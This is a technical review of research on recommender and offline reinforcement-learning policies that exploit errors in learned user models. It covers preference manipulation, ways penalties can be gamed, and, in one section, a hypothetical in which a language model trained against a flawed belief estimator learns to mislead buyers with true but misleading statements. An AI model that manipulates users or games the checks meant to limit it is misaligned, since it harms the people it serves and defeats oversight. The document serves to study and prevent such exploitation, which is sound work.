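The first set of policies were trained directly on the true users. The table shows each policy's score on the three measures in the penalized objective: engagement evaluated under users' current, initial and natural preferences. The maximum score on each measure over ten steps is 10.

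| Policy | Current | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 by moving users toward 270°. The negative natural score means that, on balance, users chose items they would have disliked if they had seen random recommendations instead.

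The penalty largely stopped the long-horizon policy from shifting users' preferences, but it also reduced engagement by 2.21 points, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though it might matter to a platform that depends on engagement. The penalized policy's total is high partly because the policy was trained to maximize that total. Plots of users' preferences provide a separate check, showing that users stayed much closer to their initial and natural preferences.

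### The learned model overrated the policy that moved users

Carroll and colleagues trained two more long-horizon policies entirely in the learned model, as a platform would have to, and scored all four policies under both the true dynamics and the learned model. Each cell below gives the true score first and the model's estimate second. The last column and the other differences discussed below are calculated here from the published totals.

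| Trained on | Current | Initial | Natural | Total | Estimate minus truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True users, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 | +2.58 |
| True users, penalty | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Learned model, penalty | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 | −0.37 |

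For the policies trained in the model, the estimate was 3.81 too high without the penalty and 0.37 too low with it. Almost all of the overestimate comes from natural preferences, where the model predicted +1.48 and the true value was −1.83. The true gap between the policy that manipulates users and the one that mostly doesn't is 12.16 points, but the model's estimates put it at 7.98, about a third too low.

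The model still ranked the penalized policy far above the other one, so a designer who used it to choose between the two would have chosen correctly. Training in the model instead of on the true users lowered the penalized policy's score by only 0.53 points, about 3% of its total.

However, a 12-point gap is an easy test of the model's ranking. Without a penalty, the myopic policy's true score is only 3.36 points higher than its long-horizon counterpart's, and the model's 2.58-point overestimate of the long-horizon policy would cancel most of that lead. The published comparison of true and estimated scores covers only long-horizon policies, so it doesn't show whether the model would have ranked this pair correctly.

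The estimates preserve the order of penalized against unpenalized policies but reverse the order of the two penalized policies, although Carroll and colleagues say that the order is preserved. The penalized policy trained on true users has a higher true total than the one trained in the model (16.05 against 15.52) but a lower estimated total (14.87 against 15.15). This is a small example of a reversed pair in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. The standard errors, all below 0.1, reflect variation between simulated interactions and not between training runs, so another run might have produced a different order.

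### How much of the overestimate was exploitation?

The unpenalized policy was rewarded only for current engagement, not for its score by natural preferences, so its training did not select for errors in that score. The policy trained on the true users serves as a control because it never interacted with the learned model. Its natural score was overestimated by 3.14 points, nearly as much as the 3.31 points for the policy trained in the model. The error seems to arise whenever a policy moves users far from their natural path, however the policy learned to do so.

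Selection is easier to see in the engagement scores. The model underestimated engagement by 1.91 for the unpenalized policy trained on true users, but overestimated it by 0.09 for the unpenalized policy trained in the model. The policy trained in the model therefore scored 0.91 higher than the other by the model's estimate, but 1.09 lower in true engagement. The inequality derived earlier allows a true loss of up to 2.00, the difference between the two errors.

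If a platform had deployed that policy, it would have predicted engagement of 6.49 and observed 6.40, so the prediction would have looked very accurate. The large error was in the natural score, which no platform can observe.

For the unpenalized policy trained on true users, the model's estimate was too low by current preferences and too high by initial and natural ones. These errors would be expected if the model underestimated how much users' preferences had changed, as models tend to do when their training data contain little change. But uncertainty in the model's predictions of where those preferences had ended up would also make it underestimate engagement, because averaging over many possible directions pulls the expected cosine toward zero.

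Uncertainty could make the network estimate a positive natural score when the true score is negative. Suppose each of the first three steps truly earns 0.5 by natural preferences and each of the last seven earns −0.5, for a total of −2. If the network loses track of the user's natural preferences after the third step and considers every direction equally likely, it scores the last seven steps at zero and estimates a total of +1.5. The published totals don't show whether the network was confidently wrong or only uncertain.

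Carroll and colleagues found that the network that estimates natural preferences was already the weakest one on held-out users from the logs, before any policy pushed users to extremes. They attribute this partly to the change of policy between the user's history and the prediction. This weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the natural score of the penalized policy trained in the model was off by only 0.02. When a policy leaves users close to their natural path, their recent choices are good evidence of what their natural preferences would be.

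### Why the penalized policy did not exploit the error

The penalized policy was rewarded for its natural score, so it could have gained from the model's error. A policy that shifted users' preferences as the unpenalized one did would have scored 3.31 points too high. Even with that error, the model would have scored it 7.98 points below the penalized policy. The overestimate would have had to be more than three times as large for such a policy to score higher than the penalized one.

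Much of that margin came from initial preferences, which the design made easy to estimate. All users started near 130°, so a network that ignored their histories and always answered 130° would have been nearly right, with an average cosine of about 0.94 between its answer and a user's true starting preference. On a real platform, people start with very different tastes, so no single answer would be nearly as accurate.

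Adding initial preferences as a second baseline narrowed the range of weights at which the model would rank the two policies trained in it wrongly. Suppose that initial and natural preferences each count $w$ times as much as current engagement, where the experiment used $w=1$. The penalized policy is truly better if $w$ is above 0.07, and the model ranks it higher if $w$ is above 0.08, so the ranking is wrong only between those values. If natural preferences were the only baseline, the thresholds would be 0.15 and 0.24. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the model would rank the unpenalized policy, which shifts users' preferences, above the penalized one, although the penalized one is truly better. These figures hold the two policies fixed, and retraining at a different weight would change them.

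The logs also covered the natural baseline unusually well. About 40% of all logged slates were the even mix that defines random recommendations, and we would expect about 540 of the 10,000 users to have seen only that mix. We would expect fewer than 30 to have seen six or more slates centered within 30° of 270°, the kind of feed that would pull users toward 270°. A penalized policy that keeps users near their natural path therefore keeps them where the networks had the most relevant data. This is consistent with the small errors for penalized policies, but the experiment did not vary coverage, so it can't show how much coverage mattered.

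The policies had little freedom to find unusual flaws in the learned model. All six of their slates were broad, and the logs included similar ones, so only the order and repetition of slates could be new. The logged interactions lasted ten steps. If the policies' interactions were equally short, errors had little time to compound.

To speed up learning, the policies received running estimates of the user's initial, current and natural preferences as inputs. The appendix says these estimates came from the hidden Markov model, the paper's term for exact inference with the true dynamics. If they also did when policies trained in the learned model, the policies had information that no platform has, which may have made the training more accurate than it could be on a platform.

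### The test with a wrong choice model

The main experiment used a correct choice model. Carroll and colleagues also trained networks with a choice model that was wrong about how consistently users choose in different parts of the circle. These networks still predicted preferences on held-out interactions about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics did. Larger errors in the choice model worsened predictions of both preferences and choices, which supports the proposal to compare candidate choice models by how well they predict users' choices.

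The test was mild because the wrong choice model kept the correct formula and changed only one parameter, and the held-out users had seen the same mixture of slates as the training users. Most importantly, the reported test measured prediction accuracy and did not include training or scoring a policy with the wrong choice model.

That omission matters because consistency creates the incentive to manipulate in this simulation. A choice model that missed the peak at 270° could hide the gain from moving users there, so a simulated policy might look harmless even without the penalty. A false peak could create an incentive that real users would not produce. Either error might not be obvious if few logged users reached that part of the circle.

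### Changes that would test exploitation

The published scores cover only finished policies. A better test would save each policy at regular intervals during training and score every version with both the model and the true dynamics. If a policy were exploiting the model, its estimated total would keep rising after its true total began to fall. Several training runs would show whether this happened reliably, and each would need a matching policy trained on true users as a control. Without that control, it would be easy to mistake the 3.31-point error in the existing results for exploitation.

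Researchers could then remove, one at a time, the features that may have protected the penalized policy. They could start users all around the circle, leave the even mix out of the logs, or let policies choose among all 72 kinds of slate. They could also train over 50 steps with logs that still last only ten, or use natural preferences as the sole baseline. If one of these changes made the penalized policy's estimated score diverge from its true score, it would show which feature had kept the two close.

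The users themselves should vary too. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. Its main patterns persisted when the recommender could observe preferences directly, so they came mostly from changes in the users rather than from estimation error. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) collects other rules from the literature, including one in which clicking on an item strengthens a preference and ignoring a recommended item weakens it. Showing users something they ignore pushes them away from it under that rule but draws them toward it under mere exposure, so a network that predicts one kind of user well could fail on the other.

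### No replication or trial with real users

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the 2022 experiment or tested its penalty in a different simulator or with real users. Carroll's list of publications includes workshop versions of the paper from 2021 and later work on manipulation and changing preferences, but no further test of the penalty. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on influenceable reward functions develops the theory instead.

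In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) looked for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content while users' interests evolve. Their policies beat the baselines on both measures in a movie simulation that starts from real data. These policies target harmful content, but a policy can shift preferences a great deal without showing any.

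Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using a random feed as the baseline. They find the idea of penalizing the wrong kinds of shift promising but say "the execution is lacking", because comparison with a random feed doesn't separate changes a user welcomes from changes the user would reject. They propose learning people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise. This would address a different problem from model error, and it would add another hidden quantity for the system to estimate.

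Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraint is closer to the 2022 penalty. It compares users' expected preferences under a new policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference and the difference at any one step. They present no experiment and acknowledge that preference dynamics would still have to be learned, so the constraint would be open to the same errors. It also compares only averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If everyone starts in the middle of a scale and a policy moves half of them to each end, the average stays the same and the constraint detects no influence.

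Studies of real platforms fill some of the gaps in the 2022 experiment, but they don't test the penalty. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses data on Amazon books to measure how hard it is for users to leave a category of recommendations, and involves no learned preference model. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) trains simulated users on YouTube Music logs and examines how they respond to policies absent from those logs. It checks the simulated users against live data on behavior, such as how many artists people select in a session, and its purpose is to learn what users already like.

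Close agreement with a simulator also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated and human users of personalized language models. Its simulated users were more alike than the humans, and their feedback developed differently over several turns. The simulated users from 2022 were also much alike, since they shared a starting point and a single rule for how their preferences changed.

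## Do policies trained on learned models of users exploit them?

Several groups have trained recommenders on learned models of users to raise sales or engagement, without penalizing preference shifts. One group found that its policies could do well with simulated shoppers but badly with real ones. Others found that wrong predictions about what users like greatly reduced a policy's score. Most of these models give each user fixed tastes, so they cannot represent how people change, although they can still be wrong about what people like.

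### Simulated shoppers on Taobao

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of customers searching for products on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping platform. One network generates customers and their searches. Another predicts whether a customer will buy something, turn to the next page or leave. For each search, the policy outputs a vector of numbers that controls which products appear, and it receives a reward of 1 for each purchase.

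The researchers fitted the simulator to about 400 million records, collected by showing some real customers the results of a random policy. The simulator reproduced the mix of customers, the purchase rates of different customer groups and the way purchases varied over a day, so it would have passed most ordinary tests of accuracy. But the researchers report that a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm could easily overfit it, producing policies that performed well in the simulator but poorly on the real platform.

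They also observed that the simulator was more faithful when the new policy resembled the historical one, although such a policy offered little improvement. They could not measure the distance between the two policies directly because in practice the historical policy is unavailable. But most historical actions were small, in the sense that their vectors were short, so they reduced the reward for unusually large actions:

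$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert - \mu,\,0\}} .$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the action vector, $\mu$ is the length above which the reduction begins, and $\rho$ sets its strength. With the published settings of $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an action of length 0.11 keeps 91% of its reward and an action of length 1.01 keeps 50%.

On the real platform, the policy trained with this constraint always led to more sales than the policy trained without it. It also beat two policies trained by supervised learning. Customers bought something on 10.1% of its result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the supervised policies. This is good evidence that a policy trained on simulated users can help a business. The evidence for exploitation is less precise, because the paper doesn't give the unconstrained policy's simulated and real scores side by side. Smaller actions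 might also have helped for another reason, such as more stable training.

The researchers also trained one policy in this simulator and another in a simpler simulator that copied customers' logged choices, then tested both policies in simulators fitted to later data. After a month, the policy from the simpler simulator did worse than random recommendations. The other policy lost its advantage more slowly.

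*Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) limits the policy separately for each user. The simulation ends when the policy takes an action outside the range in that user's history. The method also keeps rollouts short and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. A per-user limit is stricter than one for the whole population, which would let a policy show sensational news to someone who had never seen any, as long as other users had.

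Limiting each action separately does not stop a policy from repeating the same action. Suppose a reader's past slates contained between 0% and 30% sensational articles. A policy could show 30% in every session without leaving that range, even if no one in the logs had seen that much for fifty sessions in a row.

### Penalizing uncertainty favored popular items

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward where the user model is unsure. In recommendation, the model is usually least sure about items that few people have seen, so the penalty falls mainly on those items. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the penalty makes popular categories more dominant, a pattern known as the Matthew effect.

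A penalty for uncertainty can make a policy choose the option with the lower reward even when every prediction is correct. In an invented example, a viewer would get a reward of 0.7 from an obscure documentary and 0.6 from a popular comedy, and the model predicts both values exactly. Its uncertainty is 0.2 for the documentary and 0.05 for the comedy. If the penalty equals the uncertainty, the documentary scores 0.5 and the comedy 0.55, so the policy recommends the comedy.

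Gao and colleagues tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos. The reward is viewing time divided by the video's length, which the dataset provides for almost any recommendation a policy could make. A simulated session lasts at most 30 videos and ends early if the policy repeats a category too soon. The table compares a policy trained directly on the user model with two policies that include an uncertainty penalty. "Popular" categories are the largest ones, which together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

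| Training method | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Share from popular categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User model alone | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| With uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| With uncertainty penalty and variety bonus | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The uncertainty penalty raised the reward per video by 16%, as we would expect if it steered the policy away from overrated videos. But the policy also concentrated on popular categories, and sessions became shorter. Total reward fell, but by less than the reported variation, so the penalty may not have done any net harm. On a second video dataset, KuaiRand, total reward was almost the same with and without the penalty.

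The variety bonus comes from the logs. Suppose the last three videos were numbers 3, 7 and 8. The method finds every point in the logs where users had just seen those three, in any order, and measures how varied the next recommendation was. If past recommenders had shown many different items next, the state earns a high bonus. The full reward is

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E ,$$

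where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $P_U$ the model's uncertainty, and $P_E$ a measure of variety based on entropy. The bonus depends on the state and not on the next item, so the policy earns more of it by steering sessions toward states from which past recommenders branched out. In those states, the logs also contain more evidence about how people respond to different items.

The size of the gain depends on the researchers' chosen rule for ending sessions. They support the rule with logs of video viewers and music listeners, in which people who saw more repetition one day were less likely to return the next. This correlation held among people with similar levels of activity, but it doesn't establish that repetition drives people away, because people who are losing interest may also browse more narrowly.

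A good policy can still recommend a large share of popular content. In *ROLeR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on the true KuaiRec rewards, which no platform would have. It drew 56% of its recommendations from popular categories, more than any other policy in the paper's table, and earned a total reward of 36.7.

The Matthew effect could also change preferences. If people come to like what they see often, an uncertainty penalty could move viewers with unusual tastes toward popular content. A designer who adds the penalty to keep a preference model reliable might therefore cause the kind of shift that the model was meant to prevent. The preference-shift penalty would have to be strong enough to offset this, and based on accurate predictions of the shift for viewers who are rare in the logs.

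### Correcting the predicted rewards

Zhang and colleagues argue in *ROLeR* that neither caution nor variety can make up for an inaccurate reward model. Their method replaces each predicted reward with the average feedback of similar users in the logs. It also reduces the reward when those users are not very similar, because their feedback is then weaker evidence.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, write that a policy is likely to favor items that the model overrates, and that these items then disappoint users in testing. This description is close to model exploitation. Their method adds a second policy, called the selector, which chooses the comparison users and keeps revising the choice while the recommender trains. "Dynamic" in the title refers to the reward estimates, which change during training while the users' tastes stay fixed.

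In *Reward Balancing Revisited*, Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a prediction over several steps. They average several predictions for the same user and item, and treat the spread as uncertainty. They also reward variety over a longer stretch of the session.

The table gives total rewards for these methods and for a policy trained on the rewards used in testing. KuaiRec and KuaiRand contain responses to videos, Coat contains ratings of coats, and Yahoo contains ratings of music. Totals are comparable only within a column.

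| Source of rewards in training | KuaiRec | KuaiRand | Coat | Yahoo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User model, uncertainty penalty, variety bonus | 20.5 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Similar users, chosen once | 33.2 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| Comparison users, revised during training | 35.2 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Diffusion model | not tested | 14.1 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| Rewards used in testing | 36.7 | 14.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

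On KuaiRec, choosing similar users once closed 78% of the gap between the user model and the test rewards, and revising the choice during training closed 91%. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the reported variation on every dataset. The gains over the original user model on KuaiRec are much larger than that variation, so reward errors mattered there.

These totals show that reward errors reduce the reward a policy earns, but not how much of the loss comes from exploitation. A policy also loses reward when it never recommends good items because the model underrates them. To separate the two, researchers could compare the model's error on the items a policy chooses with its error on all available items. If the model overrates chosen videos by 0.3 on average but is right on average across the whole catalog, the policy has selected for overestimates. The main results of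 these papers compare final scores and don't include this test.

Only KuaiRec has an almost complete record of what every user thought of every item. For the other three datasets, the *ROLeR* experiments fill the gaps in the test rewards with a model fitted to the test data. This model is a DeepFM, the same type that supplies the original training rewards. If both models overrate the same items, a policy can exploit the error in training and still score well in testing. Bastani and colleagues found the same problem with evaluating a policy on a second model of the same type.

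### A selector that could raise its own predictions

One experiment in *DARLR* comes closer to showing exploitation. The method predicts a user's reward for an item by averaging the predicted rewards for a set of comparison users. The selector that chooses these users is normally rewarded when the recommendation has a high predicted reward, when the comparison users resemble the current user, and when they differ from one another.

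In another version, the selector received only the predicted reward. Its total on KuaiRec fell from 35.2 to 13.5, well below the 20.5 of the method that used no comparison users. On KuaiRand it fell from 13.8 to 8.6. Restoring the reward for similarity raised the totals to 34.2 on KuaiRec and 11.8 on KuaiRand. Restoring only the reward for diversity raised the total to just 15.8 on KuaiRec and lowered it further on KuaiRand.

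According to Zhang and colleagues, the failure occurs because offline data don't show whether the selector's choices are good, which biases the estimates when the selector and recommender share a reward. Exploitation would produce the same result. A selector rewarded for high predictions can choose horror fans as the comparison group for someone who dislikes horror. The predicted reward for a horror film then rises, the recommender learns to show it, and the real viewer stops watching. The reward for similarity discourages this choice.

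A preference-shift penalty could have the same weakness. In Carroll and colleagues' method, a network estimates users' initial preferences from a history that the policy has influenced. The policy chooses slates rather than comparison users, and some slates may produce a history that makes the estimated shift small. The selector experiment suggests that evidence about the baseline should meet a standard that does not depend on the policy's reward.

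### What models of fixed taste can reveal

Suppose a user model gives a person the same preferences $u$ at every step. The person's initial, current and natural preferences are then identical, so the distance that Carroll and colleagues penalize is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u - x_t^\top u\right] = 0$$

for every policy. Adding the preference-shift penalty to such a model would change nothing, however strongly the policy influenced real people.

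The user models of Gao, Zhang and their respective colleagues are of this kind. The policy's inputs change during a session because they include recent items and responses, but each user's liking for each item stays fixed. KuaiRec also has one recorded response for each user and video, so a simulated user responds to a video the same way at the start of a session as after twenty similar videos. These experiments can therefore show whether a policy exploits errors about who likes what, but not whether it exploits errors about how tastes change, because tastes are fixed in both the model and the test.

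The Taobao simulator has a similar limit. A policy can make a simulated customer more likely to buy now, but it can't change what customers want later. If a customer turns the page, the search engine gets the same customer with the same request. If the customer buys something or leaves, the simulator draws a new one from a fixed distribution. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes this design because the policy's actions have no effect on the user's next round.

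In one of Sim2Rec's test environments, clickbait has a lasting negative effect on users' satisfaction. If a learned model understated that effect, a policy could increase predicted engagement by showing too much clickbait. This environment is closer to preference change than a fixed table of ratings. But satisfaction with a platform differs from taste, and a policy might change what people want and then fully satisfy them.

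*Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies trained on simulated users often fail with real ones, because people's responses are unpredictable and vary with the type of recommendation. Changing tastes may be one cause of these failures, and a model that leaves out such changes can't predict them.

Training a policy on simulated users with fixed tastes has one safety advantage. The policy can't earn reward by changing those users, so training gives it no direct incentive for user tampering. This setup matches the comparison world in Evans and Kasirzadeh's test, where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. The policy may still change real people as a side effect, and the simulation wouldn't show this.

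A model that assumes users' tastes are fixed can predict average engagement well while missing a large shift in those tastes. Suppose viewers give a kind of video a reward of 0.2 in their first ten sessions and 0.8 in the next ten, because repeated exposure has changed their tastes. If the logs cover both periods equally, the model will predict about 0.5 throughout. A new policy that shows the same videos for twenty sessions will also average 0.5, so the prediction will match the observed average even though every viewer's taste has changed. Comparing early and late sessions would reveal the error.

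### Penalties on a listener's beliefs

Language models now simulate users during training. According to *SimRec* (2026), a simulator that reconstructs a full user profile may drift from the person's actual need over several turns. In dialogue, a system's replies can change what a person believes as well as what they want, so designers can estimate the person's beliefs and penalize replies that make those beliefs less accurate.

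Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure of deception based on the gap between a listener's beliefs and the truth. They also use reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception.

This avoids one difficulty of preference-shift penalties, because designers who know the facts can compare users' beliefs with them instead of estimating how those beliefs would have developed under random messages. Designers still need an accurate estimate of the beliefs, and a policy can exploit errors in that estimate.

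In a hypothetical example, a system sells a used car with faulty brakes. Its reward is the chance of a sale minus an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the buyer believes the brakes are safe. The system can lie about the brakes, admit the fault, or say truthfully that a mechanic looked at the car last month but leave out what the mechanic found. The estimator is accurate for direct claims but underestimates how much buyers infer from the remark about the mechanic.

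| Reply | Chance of sale | Real belief that brakes are safe | Estimated belief | Real net score | Estimated net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies about the brakes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mentions the mechanic | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Admits the fault | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The penalty would favor admitting the fault if it used correct beliefs, but with the estimated beliefs it favors mentioning the mechanic. Training would replace the outright lie with a true statement that misleads buyers almost as much. An estimator that is accurate on most conversations could still cause this if training made the misleading remark common.

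Abdulhai and colleagues report that their measure agrees with human judgments of deception better than existing measures do. That supports using it to compare conversations, but it doesn't establish that the estimated beliefs match those of real listeners once a model has trained against the estimates. Judging whether a speaker in a conversation was deceptive is a different task from deciding, as a buyer must, whether the brakes work.

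Testing the estimate itself would require real people to talk with the trained model and then state what they believe. Researchers could compare those answers with the estimates for the same conversations, then repeat the test with the model from before training. If the estimates were less accurate after training, and the added errors mostly lowered the penalty, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. Conversations from the untrained model alone could not provide this evidence, because they might rarely contain the replies that training later favors.

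## What keeps a policy where the model is reliable?

Researchers who train policies from fixed logs have several ways to stop a policy from exploiting a model's errors. Most make training more cautious where the logs contain little data, though one recent method is not explicitly cautious. The evidence comes mainly from simulated robots. Nobody appears to have combined any of these methods with a preference-shift penalty, so we have to infer how they would affect such a penalty from how they work.

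### Subtracting the model's possible error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. They fit an ensemble to the logs, start short rollouts from logged states, and train the policy on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a) ,$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

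The aim is a simulated score that never exceeds the real one. Let $C(\pi)$ be the total penalty that policy $\pi$ incurs in simulation, and suppose that it is always at least as large as the model's error about that policy's score. Then for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - C(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - C(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\,C(\pi) .$$

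The middle step holds because training picks the policy with the highest penalized score. If a good policy stays where the model is accurate, its $C$ is small, so the trained policy must be nearly as good.

For this guarantee, $u$ must be at least as large as the model's error, and $\lambda$ must be large enough to cover all the later reward that an error could lose. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the penalty subtracts 0.99 from that step's reward.

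In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by trial and error. For $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. The standard deviation measures predicted noise, so the penalty can be almost zero where the models predict the wrong outcome with little noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual measure as disagreement between models, which reflects a lack of data better than predicted noise does.

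The guarantee also requires $u$ to cover errors in the reward, unless the reward is known. With a preference-shift penalty, $u$ would have to cover errors in estimates of users' initial and natural preferences as well as in predictions of their next choice.

The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 simulated-robot datasets compared with the same algorithm without it, although some of the gains were small relative to the variation between runs. On the twelfth, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a similar penalty to real robots and trains with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues used. Adding an uncertainty penalty to their method should therefore be technically easy.

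The penalty can fail when rewards are rare. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), Yu's method and a related one succeeded less than 10% of the time on nearly all tasks. The paper attributes this to the penalty hindering learning. If a policy earns a reward of 1 after 100 steps but loses 0.02 to the penalty at every step, its total is −1, so doing nothing looks better. A platform that rewards its policy only for return visits could have this problem.

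### Ending the simulation at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. It trains four models and measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions for a state and action. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, where every step gives a large negative reward. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward from halting is −99.

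When the policy trained on an unprotected model, without the boundary, its real score on three of four robots could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With the boundary, learning was much steadier, and the simulated score never substantially exceeded the real one. This is better evidence against exploitation than a high final score, because it compares simulated and real scores throughout training.

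Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This can help a robot, but a policy that changes people could exploit it. The logs may cover users who have always had extreme tastes quite well but include almost nobody whose tastes are becoming extreme. A policy might incur an uncertainty penalty of 1 in each of five sessions while it shifts a user's tastes, then gain 0.2 in engagement in each of the next fifty, for a total penalty of 5 and a total gain of 10. A hard boundary could prevent this, provided that the models' predictions differ for users whose tastes are shifting.

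### Staying close to the logged policy

Policy constraints don't require a model of users. Yu and colleagues compare their method with two examples, BEAR and BRAC. BEAR keeps the learned policy to actions that the logged policy might have taken, and BRAC penalizes differences between the learned and logged policies' action probabilities.

These constraints work well when the logs cover a narrow range of behavior. On data from one partly trained walking robot, a version of BRAC scored 81.3 and Yu's method scored 17.8. But constraints also limit how much a policy can improve on the logged behavior. Yu and colleagues tested this with logs of a robot that had learned to run, using a reward for jumping. Their method scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged attempt and at most 1,070 for the constrained methods.

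If a platform's old recommender was already shifting people's preferences, a policy that stays close to it will probably do the same. A policy can also keep repeating an action that the constraint allows, as with the per-user limits in *Sim2Rec*. Suppose the logged policy chooses uniformly among six kinds of slate, and a constraint allows the new policy to triple the probability of any one kind. The chance of showing ten slates of that kind in a row can then rise from one in 60 million to one in 1,024.

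Staying close to a reference policy can also fail to protect a system that keeps learning after deployment. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in language models trained to reason, more conservative offline training amplified reward hacking during later online training. The result concerns flawed reward models rather than models of users, but it is a reason to doubt that a cautious start makes later updates safe.

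### Training against the least favorable model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, argue that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, so they do without them. Their algorithm alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to raise its simulated score. The other changes the model to lower that score while still predicting the logs, by minimizing

$$\lambda V^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{\log}\left[\log \hat T(s',r \mid s,a)\right] .$$

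Here $V^\pi$ is the policy's score in the model, and $\hat T$ is the probability that the model assigns to the logged next state $s'$ and reward $r$. The second term keeps the model accurate where there is plenty of data, but where there is none, nothing stops the first term from making the predicted outcome bad.

Across 12 robot datasets, this method scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates. On some datasets, though, it scored highest without them. On six maze tasks it totaled 67, compared with 378 for the best method that used no model. Rigter and colleagues chose among three settings for each dataset by testing the policies in the real simulator. When they chose without those tests, the total for the robot datasets fell to 786.

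With a preference-shift penalty, the adversary would search for a model of users that fits the logs and makes the policy look as harmful as possible. In the earlier example of moderate and extreme users, the estimator gave each extreme user a 9% chance of having been shifted. Had that estimate been above 40%, converting users would no longer have raised the policy's score. The formal version of RAMBO limits the mean squared difference, over the logs, between the model's predicted probabilities and those of the best-fitting model. Extreme users make up about 1.1% of the logs, so raising their estimate from 0.09 to 0.40 adds only $0.011 \times 0.31^2 \approx 0.001$ to that mean.

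Extreme users are so rare in the logs that the adversary can change their estimate without worsening the overall fit much. Conversion would be unprofitable under a limit slightly above 0.001 but profitable under a tighter one, and the designer can't tell from the logs which limit to choose.

### Long rollouts without pessimism

Researchers in this field usually combine short rollouts with some form of pessimism. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question both in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They begin with a choice between two options, one known to give an average reward of 0.5 and one absent from the data. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always takes the known option. A Bayesian policy, which maximizes its average score over the models that fit the data, tries the unknown option briefly and keeps it if the reward is higher. This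 policy loses a little reward when the unknown option is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

The NEUBAY algorithm extends the idea to long tasks. It trains 100 models and picks one at random to use throughout each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognize from the responses so far which kind of world it is in. NEUBAY doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward for uncertainty. It ends a rollout only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logs, and a value function then estimates the remaining reward.

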